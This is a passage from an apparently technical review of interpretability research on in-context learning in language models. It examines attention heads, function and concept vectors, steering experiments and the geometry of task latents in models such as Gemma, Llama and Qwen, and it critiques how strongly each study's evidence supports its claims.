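Without demonstrations, the prompt is just "pen hat" and contains no rule. Patching 16 of Gemma's 208 heads made it answer with the first word, "pen", 56% of the time. When the saved activations came from ABB prompts, it gave the second word 73% of the time. Patching random heads didn't help.

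However, the long prompt ends in the same query, so the retrieval heads' output might already contain the finished answer, "pen". Wessel argues against this because patching only the retrieval heads gives 67% with one demonstration and 18% with none, while injecting the answer should give the full 99%. This argument isn't very strong, because those heads might carry only part of the signal for "pen".

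The control with different words is more convincing because the answer to the long prompt no longer appears in the short one, so any improvement has to come from something like "same as the first". Changing the words made almost no difference in Llama. With one demonstration, Gemma kept about 70% of the improvement and Qwen about half. So Llama's induction heads seem to carry the rule almost independently of the words, while in the other two models the rule is mixed with something specific to the words.

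This control covers only the induction heads, because retrieval heads from a prompt with different words would bring in the wrong word. Direct copying could therefore still explain some of the 88% and the 56%. The rise from 1% to 23% in Gemma and from 3% to 39% in Llama is the safest evidence that the later layers can apply a rule without any demonstrations.

The models also differ in which stage limits their performance. With one demonstration in the prompt, patching only the abstraction heads raised Llama's score from 60% to 82% and Qwen's from 27% to 57%, but Gemma's only from 17% to 20%.

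### A function vector in place of demonstrations

For each rule, Wessel also built a function vector in Gemma from the outputs of 29 heads, averaged over many prompts with ten demonstrations. Because it is an average, the vector can't contain the answer to any one prompt. She added it to Gemma's activations on prompts without demonstrations and then removed one set of heads at a time.

| Condition | ABA | ABB |
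|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Vector added, induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

Removing the induction heads didn't reduce performance on ABB and reduced it moderately on ABA, so the vector can mostly replace them. It can't replace the retrieval heads, because without them the model has the rule but mostly fails to turn it into a word. This is good evidence for two separate steps, where the first supplies a role and the second finds the word in that role.

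The vector had to be scaled to 25 times its natural strength to reach these figures. Accuracy on ABA was only 2% at natural strength and 55% at ten times that. The 86% is therefore weaker evidence of what happens in an ordinary prompt, as with the doubled activations in the geography swaps. The vector's direction does matter, though, since a random vector of the same length did not work.

Wessel concludes that demonstrations supply input to a computation that is already in the weights. The evidence supports that fairly well for this task, but the answer is always one of the two words in the query, so the last step only has to copy it. She also measured head effects in Gemma on letter puzzles, such as changing "a b c" to "a b d", where the model has to produce a new letter. The same induction head and retrieval head again had the largest effects of their types, and those effects grew with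 more demonstrations, but the top abstraction heads were different.

### Demonstrations that supply the second step

In the geography puzzles and the ABA patterns, demonstrations only have to indicate which familiar operation to apply. When the answers are arbitrary labels, demonstrations also have to show which label goes with which concept. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters demonstrations such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo". For the query "I would not go back to that place", the answer is "bar". The intermediate concept is the class of the sentence, here a complaint. Nothing in the weights connects complaints with "bar", so the step from class to label has to come from the prompt.

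Gao and Gao found that about twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each demonstrated sentence into the residual stream at its label token. At the end of the prompt, about ninety later heads compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels of those that match.

Replacing one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class, while keeping its label, shifted the odds between the two labels away from the correct one by a factor of about 18 on average. Patching only the information that later heads use for the comparison, at the label tokens in nine layers, reproduced about four fifths of the shift. Replacing the sentence with a different one of the same class had almost no effect, so the shift depends on the sentence's class rather than its wording.

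The choice between "build" and "strengthen" is too simple for this task. The heads that read the labels already exist, as in Wessel's account, but each demonstration also stores a new association for them to read.

More demonstrations can also activate the reading heads. When every label in the prompt appears only once, these heads attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and favour no label. Qwen 3 (4B) answered with one of the labels in only 10% of such prompts, but Llama 3.2 (3B) did so in 67%. A separate signal indicates whether any label has appeared twice. Adding this signal artificially in Qwen shifted attention back to the demonstrations and made the correct label more likely. About a quarter to a third of that improvement came through the reading heads, and the rest through components that Gao and Gao did not identify.

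A similar switch might explain why Gemma-2-27B partly separates countries after two demonstrations but hardly uses that separation, though Hong and colleagues did not test for such a switch.

### Where in the prompt the task appears

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* tested whether a model's representation of a task builds up steadily as it reads the demonstrations. The paper used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The prompts had up to 32 question-and-answer demonstrations, all formatted with the same "Q:" and "A:". The researchers took a task vector from each of these formatting tokens and inserted it into a prompt without demonstrations.

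On most tasks, only the vector from the colon just before the answer could make the model perform the task, and vectors from the other tokens gave accuracy close to zero. But once the model had seen one full example, a linear probe could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from almost any of these tokens. Differences in vocabulary between tasks may explain some of the probe's accuracy, although it still did well on tasks that share a vocabulary. So information about the task is present through most of the prompt, but the model forms a vector that can make it perform the task only when an answer is due. When an answer had several parts that each needed a different operation, vectors for the later parts formed only at the commas before them.

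More demonstrations gave better vectors at the colon before the answer on 12 of the 14 tasks. The two exceptions involve counting colours or fruit in short lists. The models got better at these with more demonstrations, but even with 32, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy. The researchers suggest that counting needs the model to track a state, which a single vector may not capture.

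With more demonstrations, the vectors tended to become shorter and less varied in Gemma 3, but became longer and more varied in some Qwen 3 models. The growing effects that Wessel measured could therefore come from the model writing a more accurate signal, not necessarily a larger one.

### Smaller models

Hong and colleagues also gave the geography puzzles to Gemma-2-2B, with 20 demonstrations. Its accuracy was much lower than that of the 27B model.

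| Source | Capital | Calling code |
|---|---|---|
| City | 71.7% | 47.5% |
| University | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| Landmark | 66.7% | 23.3% |

These figures are unexpected if the model first works out the country and then looks up a fact about it. If it identified the country equally well whatever the prompt asked for, a source that was hard for capitals should also be hard for calling codes. But universities are the worst source for capitals and the best for calling codes. University names often contain a city, so the model may sometimes give that city instead of the capital. That wouldn't explain why landmarks are such a poor source for calling codes.

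A few heads, mainly in layers 15 and 22, still had an effect in the swap from university–calling-code prompts to city–capital prompts. The effect was much weaker than in the 27B model, and the heads separated Italy from Spain noticeably but less cleanly. Hong and colleagues conjecture that larger models have more specialised components for processing concepts.

Two model sizes from one family can't establish such a trend, particularly when the evidence for the smaller model comes from a single kind of swap. The smaller model's low accuracy is also a confounder. Gemma-2-2B with 20 demonstrations somewhat resembles the 27B model with two: in both, the heads partly separate the countries, and patching those heads has a weak effect. Comparing the models at equal accuracy would show whether size matters apart from accuracy.

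Results on other tasks suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of heads for arbitrary labels in four models from one family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. But OLMo 2 (1B), which is larger than the smallest of these, never developed the reading heads during training and never learned the task.

Gemma-2-2B has a clear three-stage circuit for ABA patterns and solves nearly all of them with ten demonstrations, so it can evidently combine several steps when the last one is to copy a word from the prompt. It might therefore struggle with the geography puzzles because it often doesn't know which country a university or landmark is in. Testing each step separately, as Khandelwal and Pavlick did for their tasks, would show how much of the difference between the two Gemma models comes from missing knowledge.

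## How are numerical task latents represented?

In an "add k" prompt such as "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", the hidden number 4 is a task latent, not a step computed from the query. Experiments on this number can show how a model represents what its demonstrations have in common, but not whether it computes intermediate concepts from a query, such as China when it is given Shanghai and must name the country's capital, Beijing.

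Other arithmetic does have an intermediate concept. To add 2, 5 and 4, a model might first compute 7. In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues report isolating representations of such partial sums in four open models with about 7 to 12 billion parameters.

Because k lies on a scale, one can ask whether an activation halfway between two others produces behaviour that is also halfway.

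### A model that has only ever added k

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, the source of the factual puzzles, also reports experiments on very small transformers that Hong and colleagues trained from scratch on a single kind of task. Each model has two layers, one attention head per layer, and vectors with 128 entries.

In the "add k" task, the model learns to predict the second number in each pair of whole numbers. Every number is a separate token with its own vector, so the input format doesn't encode that 5 lies between 4 and 6. The offsets k start at 1 and increase in steps of 3. A model trained on four offsets learns to add 1, 4, 7 and 10, and a model trained on sixteen learns offsets up to 46.

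The task vector for an offset comes from the trained model:

1. Run the model on 200 sequences that share the offset but contain different numbers.
2. Save the output of the second layer's attention at the last position.
3. Average the 200 outputs.

Hong and colleagues chose this location because outputs for the same offset clustered strongly there. They also trained linear probes at several points in the model. The offset k became decodable at the second layer's attention, and the answer became decodable in the MLP that follows, as expected if the model first infers k and then adds it to the query.

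They mistakenly introduce the probes as a way to "provide causal evidence for disentanglement". A probe can show that the offset is decodable, but not that the MLP uses it. The causal evidence in these experiments comes from steering. This distinction matters in practice because *From Isolation to Entanglement* found that correlational measures were not enough to establish what steering a feature would affect.

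### From a line to an offset in between

Hong and colleagues used principal component analysis to see how the task vectors are arranged. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. With 4, 8 or 16 offsets, the first direction accounted for more than 99.9% of the variance, and the offsets appeared along it in order.

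The model could instead have given each offset its own unrelated direction, like separate labels. With 16 equally distinct labels, the best single direction would account for only about 7% of the variance. The actual arrangement shows that the model has learned that the offsets form an ordered series, even though its input consists of arbitrary tokens.

The order doesn't establish that the spacing is even, or that the rest of the model reads positions along the line as quantities. Steering tests both. Hong and colleagues blended the vectors for the smallest and largest offsets, t₁ and t_K, and used the blend to steer the model:

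(1 − β)t₁ + βt_K

This should make the model add (1 − β)k₁ + βk_K. For example, the model that learned to add 1, 4, 7 and 10 might be given the query 20.

| β | Offset the blend should produce | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 24 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 27 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |

For every value of β tested, the model's top answer was usually the target, and the target was among its top three answers almost 100% of the time. This is good evidence that the model uses the position on the line to determine how much to add.

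A blend could instead represent uncertainty about which rule applies. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that a model given limited context represents its information about the task as a weighted average of task vectors. If two thirds of "add 1" plus one third of "add 10" works this way, the model should answer 21 or perhaps 30 for an input of 20, but not 24. Hong and colleagues scored those answers too, and the high accuracy for the target counts against this interpretation. However, "add k" may be an unusually easy case, because one demonstration determines k exactly and the small model therefore has little need to represent uncertainty.

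Some blends are also more demanding than others. A blend with a target of 4 should nearly coincide with the task vector for an offset the model already knows, whereas a target of 5 (β = 4/9) requires the model to add a number it never added in training. Hong and colleagues summarise all the blends together, so their result is less informative about new offsets than about familiar ones. They also kept β between 0 and 1, so they didn't test offsets outside the trained range. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* argues that learning a new task can require activations outside the span of the known task vectors, so going further along the line may not produce "add 13".

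### When the line becomes a helix

In a harder version of the task, with 32 offsets in steps of 1, the task vectors lay on what looks like a small helix instead of a line, with odd and even offsets on two separate arcs. Two directions accounted for 84.48% of the variance and three for about 96.1%. Accuracy reached only about 90%, compared with nearly 100% in the easier version.

The helix could mean that more offsets need more dimensions, but it could also result from the gap between offsets falling from 3 to 1, or from the model not having fully learned the task. The range of offsets also became smaller, with a maximum of 32 instead of 46. Training a model on 16 offsets in steps of 1 would help to separate these explanations.

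Hong and colleagues don't report steering for the 32-offset model. A weighted average of two points on a helix generally lies off the helix, so the averaging method that worked for the line might fail here even if the model uses the helix to add. Steering would have to move the activation along the curve instead.

### Circles and rectangles

In the circle task, the model has to predict the next point in a sequence of points on a circle centered on the origin. The radius, between 1 and 4, stays fixed within a sequence. The points move clockwise or anticlockwise, and each step size repeats two, three or four times in a row, which makes some of the steps predictable. Hong and colleagues took the task vectors from the middle of the sequence and averaged them over 100 sequences for each radius.

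For clockwise sequences, the first two directions accounted for most of the variance, and the radii again appeared in order. Only the radius varies between these averages, so the vectors are more naturally thought of as a curve within a plane, although the paper describes them as lying on a two-dimensional surface. Clockwise and anticlockwise sequences formed separate groups, so the vectors also encode the direction of travel.

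The rectangle task has two numerical latents, the lengths of the sides. The points move around a rectangle centred on the origin, with five evenly spaced on each edge. Hong and colleagues plotted task vectors for 64 combinations of side lengths, and the vectors formed a smooth two-dimensional surface.

| Task | Number of tasks in training | Directions | Variance explained | Steering reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
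| Add k, steps of 3 | 4, 8 or 16 | 1 | Over 99.9% | Yes |
| Add k, steps of 1 | 32 | 3 | About 96.1% | No |
| Circle | 16, 32 or 64 | 2 | 97.05%, 96.44%, 93.68% | Yes |
| Rectangle | 32 | 2 | 91.97% | No |

Hong and colleagues steered the circle model by blending the vectors for two radii, then measured the predicted point's distance from the origin. They compared this distance with the original radius, the opposite radius and the target radius in between. The mean squared error was lowest for the target.

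That is a weaker standard than the one for "add k". If the two original radii were 1 and 4 and the target was 2.5, a prediction with a radius of 3.2 would miss by 0.7 and still be closer to the target than to either original radius. The measure also ignores the point's angle, so steering could get the radius right but make the angle wrong.

The circle task has another weakness as an example of a task latent. Every point on the circle is at distance r from the origin, so the model can read the radius off the last point without using the earlier ones. An activation that encodes the radius might just encode the size of the current input. However, steering the activation moves the prediction towards the target even though the last point still has its original radius, so the model must be getting at least some of its information about the radius from the steered activation.

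The rectangle would be a better test of inference from context. A point on the right-hand edge gives the rectangle's width but usually not its height, so the model has to combine information from several points. But without steering, the evidence from rectangles shows only that the lengths can be decoded.

### Three heads in Llama

The small models did only these tasks. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined how Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model trained on ordinary text, represents k. The queries ran from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30. With five demonstrations, the model answered 87% of queries correctly.

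Todd and colleagues had built function vectors from attention heads by scoring the heads one at a time. Hu and colleagues also built function vectors from attention heads, but chose the heads by giving each of the 1,024 a weight between 0 and 1 and optimising all the weights together. The goal was for the weighted sum of the heads' average outputs to make the model add k without demonstrations. A penalty on the weights pushed most of them to zero and left 33 heads. Summing these heads' outputs gave 85% accuracy, compared with 31% for the 33 heads picked by Todd and colleagues' method.

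The optimisation used only 25 of the 30 values of k. On the other five, the weighted vector reached 87%, compared with 92% with demonstrations, so the choice of heads wasn't fitted to particular offsets.

Some of the 33 heads might only signal that the answer should be a number. To find the ones that carry k, Hu and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over all values of k, which keeps the format but removes the information about which number to add. This left three important heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13.

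| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five demonstrations, no intervention | 87% |
| No demonstrations, vector from all 33 heads | 85% |
| Same vector, with k in only the three main heads | 79% |
| Same vector, with k in only the best head | 21% |
| Same vector, with k in only the best head, at six times its strength | 85% |
| Five demonstrations, without k in the three main heads | 43% |

The best head evidently contains nearly all the information needed to add k, but its normal output is too weak to determine the answer alone. The last row is the most relevant to ordinary prompting. Removing k from the three heads halved accuracy, while removing it from random sets of three heads usually made almost no difference. Accuracy was still 43%, well above chance, so other parts of the model must also carry k or compensate when it is removed from these heads.

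### Units and tens

Each head's output has 128 dimensions. Six of them accounted for 97% of the variance between the 30 values of k, and keeping only those six in each of the three heads lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%.

In the small model, one direction simply increased with k. In Llama, most of the directions rise and fall. Hu and colleagues found that they could rearrange the six dimensions of the best head to match waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value for 4, 14 and 24, so it carries information about the last digit. The waves with periods of 25 and 50 change slowly enough to indicate the rough size of k. (The longest doesn't complete a full cycle between 1 and 30, so "periodic" is a generous description of it.)

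A good fit might be weak evidence when there are six dimensions and a free choice of periods, so Hu and colleagues tested the interpretation by intervening on the activation. When they kept only the four dimensions for the last digit, the model usually got the last digit right even when the full answer was wrong. When they removed those four dimensions, it often got the last digit wrong, and these errors accounted for almost all of its wrong answers. So the model seems to use these dimensions for the last digit.

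The evidence for a separate odd–even signal is weaker. Removing the direction with a period of 2 did not substantially increase errors, even errors about whether the answer was odd or even. Hu and colleagues suggest that this may be because guessing parity succeeds half the time. Another possibility is that the other waves contain enough information to recover parity.

If the account of Llama is right, steering by simple interpolation, which worked in the small model, should often fail in Llama. If numbers were represented along a line, an equal blend of the vectors for "add 2" and "add 12" would give "add 7". But 2 and 12 have the same position on every wave with a period of 2, 5 or 10, so the blend has that position too, and the dimensions for the last digit still indicate 2. Only the slower waves could move towards 7.

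### Where the heads get k

Hu and colleagues also traced how the heads obtain k from the demonstrations. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier tokens, so they could examine each contribution separately. The largest came from the demonstrated answers. In "5→9", the contribution from the 9 resembled the vector for "add 4". This held even when the demonstrations in a prompt had different offsets, which suggests that the model computes a difference for each demonstration before combining them.

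The model doesn't seem to simply average independent estimates from the demonstrations. Across prompts with the same k, the strength of one demonstration's signal was mostly negatively correlated with the strength of the others. Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, where later demonstrations compensate for errors in earlier ones. The correlations are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish causation. One could test it by weakening the first demonstration's signal and checking whether the later signals grow.

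The other tested models only partly follow this pattern. In two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, three heads in one layer carried much of the information about k, and vectors from those heads gave higher accuracy than five demonstrations (60% against 50% in one version, 70% against 64% in the other). These models can apparently add k more reliably than they can infer it from examples.

Qwen-2.5-7B was better at the task, with 91% accuracy from demonstrations, but its best three heads reached only 29%, and the weighted sum of all its heads reached 61%. Three heads explain much less of the behaviour in Qwen than in Llama. Only one of the three had a wave-like pattern, while the other two changed abruptly between the ranges 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30. Hu and colleagues conjecture that this is because Qwen splits numbers into digits, whereas Llama has a single token for each number below 100.

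### What training from scratch controls for

Llama's vectors for k might have waves because the model learned to represent all numbers that way in pretraining, as Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on ordinary addition suggests. In that case, the geometry wouldn't reveal much about in-context learning in particular.

The small models could not have inherited their geometry that way, since they began with no knowledge of numbers. Hong and colleagues conclude that the geometry arises only from the structure of the task. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the architecture, the training procedure and the choice of offsets could also affect the geometry, and the change from a line to a helix shows that details of the setup matter. But the experiments show that a transformer can learn an ordered scale from examples of addition alone.

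Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, give a more general reason to expect compact representations. They analyse simplified regression models of in-context learning in which tasks differ along only a few coordinates. In these models, the prediction splits exactly into a regression on those coordinates and an error from everything outside them, so information about the task should concentrate in a small subspace. They caution that finding such a subspace doesn't identify the whole circuit.

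Training a model from scratch can't show that large models work the same way. A model that only ever adds k doesn't have to distinguish this task from others, and it can use its whole second layer for the offset. Finding which heads carry the task information is also much less informative in this model than in Llama. With one attention head in each layer, only two heads could bring information from the demonstrations to the last position, whereas Hu and colleagues narrowed 1,024 heads in Llama down to three.

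According to the abstract of the ICLR version, "small and large models can indeed disentangle and utilize latent concepts". This fairly summarizes the two sets of experiments, but those on small models provide evidence about a task latent and those on the large model about an intermediate concept. Neither set tests both in the same model. A small transformer trained on "add k, then double" would have both a task latent, k, which comes from the demonstrations, and an intermediate concept, x + k, which also depends on the query. One could then steer k and check whether the representation of x + k changes by the right amount before the model doubles it.

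## Can a model represent a concept without using it?

In the small "add k" models, blending two task vectors changed how much the models added, so the models evidently used what the vectors represented. Models don't always use what they represent, though. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that the attention heads that represent a relation most consistently are not the ones that contribute most to applying it.

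By "concept" they mean a relation such as "opposite of", which is a task latent, not an intermediate concept like China. They tested seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. They presented each relation in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions. They wrote 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of relation and format, and ran all 1,050 on two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and two of Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

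A fully abstract representation of "opposite of" would be the same in all three formats. If models used such representations to solve these tasks, a search for the attention heads that help produce the answer and a search for the heads that represent a concept the same way across formats should find many of the same heads.

### Two ways to rank the heads

The first ranking is causal and closely follows the method that Todd and colleagues used for function vectors. A head's score is how much its average output from intact antonym prompts helps the right answer, "dirty", in a spoiled prompt without a rule, such as "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →":

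effect of head a = P(right answer | spoiled prompt, a replaced) − P(right answer | spoiled prompt)

They average this over the prompts in each combination and then over the combinations. Most heads score close to zero.

The second ranking uses representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For one head, they collect the outputs on all 1,050 prompts and compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which gives a table S. They compare S with an ideal table M, which has a 1 wherever two prompts share a relation and a 0 everywhere else, whatever the formats. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two:

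similarity score of head a = ρ(Sₐ, M)

Here is a small example with invented similarities for four prompts. Two are lists of word pairs and two are multiple-choice quizzes.

| Pair of prompts | Ideal value | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym list, antonym quiz | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Plural list, plural quiz | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Antonym list, plural list | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Antonym quiz, plural quiz | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
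| Antonym list, plural quiz | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym quiz, plural list | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Score** | | **0.83** | **0** |

Head A groups the prompts by relation and gets the highest similarity score possible in this example, which is below 1 because the ideal values contain ties. Head B groups them by format and scores zero. The similarity and causal scores can rank heads differently because the first compares a head's outputs with each other and the second measures the head's effect on the model's answers.

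Opiełka and colleagues add up the outputs of the top heads in each ranking. The causal ranking gives a function vector, and the similarity ranking gives what they call a concept vector.

### How separate are the two sets of heads?

In all four models, the two rankings have none of their top five heads in common. The next table adds the overlap that unrelated rankings would produce on average, which is 100² divided by the number of heads in the model.

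| Model | Heads in total | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 784 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

There are so many heads that two unrelated top fives would almost never overlap, so the zero overlaps show that the rankings differ, not that they are opposed. Further down the rankings, the overlap is about three to seven times what chance would give, possibly in part because both kinds of head are in similar layers. Still, "largely distinct" fairly describes only the heads at the top.

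In Llama 70B, function vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal between word lists and multiple-choice questions, but very similar within one type of format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Concept vectors, by contrast, group mainly by relation, although they also encode some information about the format (their similarity within a format type is 0.55).

Opiełka and colleagues also tested quizzes in which the model had to answer with the word itself instead of a letter. The function vectors still grouped by format, so letter answers don't explain on their own why the multiple-choice vectors stand out.

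### Steering "salty"

To see what the vectors do, they wrote prompts that are ambiguous between two tasks. One prompt gives three pairs of antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and ends in "salty". Llama 70B normally continues with the more recent task. It gives the first piece of "salé", the French for "salty", a probability of 49%, and the antonym "sweet" 2%.

They then added an antonym vector to the residual stream at the last token. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points, for each format the vector came from.

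| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The French function vector favours what look like the first pieces of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet", so it carries the relation and also makes French output more likely. This effect isn't specific to French, since function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translations almost as much. The multiple-choice function vector mostly produces the bracket before an answer letter. The concept vector favours "sweet" in all three cases.

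A more demanding version of the test used a prompt that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations and ended in "vivo" ("alive"). A concept vector from English antonym prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym, "muerto", rather than an English word. The vector seems to supply the antonym relation, while the prompt determines the language. This resembles the swap that produces Bern, because the predicted answer combines information from two sources.

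### What the dissociation does and doesn't establish

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models contain abstract representations of relations, but that "these differ from those that drive [in-context learning] performance". The evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that the most abstract heads are not the ones with the largest effects when restored on their own.

Concept vectors affect the output, as the "salty" example shows, though usually less than function vectors do when the formats match. They have very little effect on prompts without demonstrations. Opiełka and colleagues therefore suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one already in the prompt. The steering needed vectors at 10 to 15 times their natural strength, so it shows only that later layers can respond to these representations.

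The causal ranking restores one head's output at a time in a prompt with no rule. It finds heads that can bring back the task on their own, but would miss a head whose output helps only in combination with others. Removing the concept heads while the model processes intact prompts would test whether it needs them, but Opiełka and colleagues don't report such a test. They also leave open whether the concept heads detect the relation that the function-vector heads then carry out, or form a separate backup.

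Nearly orthogonal vectors can still share a component that affects the answer. Moving the best head's output from multiple-choice prompts into spoiled English word lists raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average, so the two formats must share something that matters, even if it is a small part of each vector. In the other direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02. The heads that worked between formats were again mostly function-vector heads and never the top concept heads, so the causal ranking doesn't depend on patching within one format.

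An intervention that fails at one token can also succeed when it covers more of the prompt. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) could identify the task with 100% accuracy from the activation at the last token of the demonstrations in Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing that activation with one from another task never made the model perform the other task, at any layer. Replacing the activations at all the demonstrated answers made the model switch tasks in 94% of cases for one pair of tasks. The average over 56 pairs was only 17%, and most of the successes involved tasks with similar output formats. But for the pairs where the switch worked, the single token held one of several copies of the task information, and the model could perform the task without that copy.

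### The right latent with a poor prediction stage

A model can also use a representation badly. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) tests a common explanation for why in-context learning generalises poorly. The explanation is that transformers take a shortcut, comparing the query with the demonstrations and blending the answers of the most similar ones without working out the rule.

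They trained small transformers from scratch in two versions with similar numbers of parameters. With D for the demonstrations and x for the query, the versions compute

standard model: p(y | x, D)

bottleneck model: p(y | x, z(D))

In the standard model, the query can attend to every demonstration. In the bottleneck model, one network compresses the demonstrations into a short vector z(D). A second network receives only that vector and the query, so it can't use the shortcut of comparing the query directly with the demonstrations.

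The tasks included several kinds of regression and classification, the visual patterns called Raven's matrices, a game about how potions change stones, and real gene expression data. For regression and classification, Mittal and colleagues tested generalisation with queries spread three times as widely as in training. For the other tasks, they used new combinations of familiar parts, such as pairs of switched-off genes that did not appear together in training.

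The bottleneck gave no significant advantage over the standard model. Both models did about equally well on the usual kind of query. Both did much worse on the widely spread regression queries, where the standard model was slightly better. Both generalised fairly well in classification and on the new combinations.

In most tasks, however, a linear probe could recover the true task latent from the bottleneck z(D), even though training did not explicitly reward encoding it. Adding such a reward made almost no difference. So Mittal and colleagues replaced the second network with the known prediction function. In linear regression, this means projecting z(D) to the dimension of the true weights and taking the dot product with the query. The models then generalised much better and effectively solved most of the tasks where the function was known.

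Suppose the rule is y = 2x and the training queries lie mostly between −2 and 2. A bottleneck model can infer the coefficient 2 perfectly. But training only required its second network to approximate multiplication in that range, so for a query of 6 it may answer 9 instead of 12. The known function multiplies correctly for any query. Nonlinear regression was an exception, where even the known function performed poorly. The latent in that task is all the weights of another small network, which Mittal and colleagues think are too hard to infer from the demonstrations.

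These models do use the latent, because the second network has no other source of information about the task. Mittal and colleagues confirmed this in the potion game by finding a ten-dimensional part of z(D) that they could swap between two games that differed in one rule. After the swap, the model gave the answers that the other rule requires. The same search failed in the standard model. The standard model may have no such latent, or it may spread the latent over many layers and tokens, where the search would miss it.

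In a two-step task, a model might correctly represent an intermediate concept such as China and still answer badly because the second step works only for some countries. Finding the right intermediate doesn't guarantee the generalisation that makes two-step computation attractive.

### Information that a model uses in one setting and not another

Whether a model uses a representation can depend on the task. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) examines sequences in which a hidden state determines which symbol is likely to appear next. In some sequences, the latest symbol predicts the next one well, while in others a good prediction requires keeping track of the hidden state. Statistics about which symbol tends to follow which were easy to decode from the activations in both kinds of sequence. Patching those statistics steered the output almost as well as patching the ideal estimate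 of the hidden state in the first kind but had essentially no effect in the second, a difference that probing alone would not have shown.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "inert" in a given context if it is decodable but plays no causal role in the response. Their models read a long sequence of unrelated words produced by a random walk on a hidden grid, so each word was a grid neighbour of the one before it. After enough words, the activations for neighbouring words became more alike, and their overall arrangement came to mirror the grid.

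Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters reliably continued the walk with a valid next word when it was part of their own unfinished reply. They struggled to do this when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to answer after a few formatting tokens. The grid was about equally visible in the activations in both cases.

A second task gave examples of a rule such as "two steps down the grid". Accuracy reached about 40% on the small grid and was mostly lower elsewhere. Some of the models got more than 75% right when the prompt spelled out each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. But the activations for words in the examples matched the grid less closely than the activations for words in the walk. So the models may have failed partly because the representation had weakened, rather than because they had it and didn't use it.

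These grids are new to the model, whereas countries and antonyms appeared in its training data. If demonstrations mainly supply input to existing circuits, as Wessel proposes, a model may have circuits that take a country as input but none for positions on an invented grid.

### When clearer representations come with better answers

Other results suggest that representation and use usually occur together. Han and colleagues found that their small regression models developed separate representations of the tasks together with separate methods for solving them. They then looked for the same link in pretrained language models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B.

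The experiments used two families of tasks, with similar inputs within each family. In one, the model reads a sentence and gives the first noun, verb or other part of speech. In the other, it combines two binary numbers with an operation such as AND or XOR. Each family has six tasks and a control in which the answers are random.

They measure how well a model separates the tasks with a score called task decodability:

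1. Collect the activations just before the answer on 100 prompts per task, at the layer that separates the tasks best.
2. For each activation, find its ten nearest neighbours and let them vote on which task it belongs to.
3. Count how often the vote is right.

Tasks with higher decodability mostly had higher accuracy in Llama and Gemma models of several sizes. Decodability and accuracy also rose together during the training of OLMo-7B. Even with ten demonstrations, the model's representations of XOR still overlapped with those of the random control, and its accuracy on XOR was low.

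This correlation could arise because some tasks are easier. So Han and colleagues patched in the average activation for the right task, which improved accuracy by up to about 14% for well-separated tasks such as AND and "first noun", but only about 2% for poorly separated ones. Patching in the average for the random control reduced accuracy by up to about 15% for well-separated tasks and 6% for poorly separated ones. The model thus depends more on its representation of a task when that representation is well separated.

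They also trained either the first or the last ten of Llama's 32 layers on the tasks, or improved the prompt instead.

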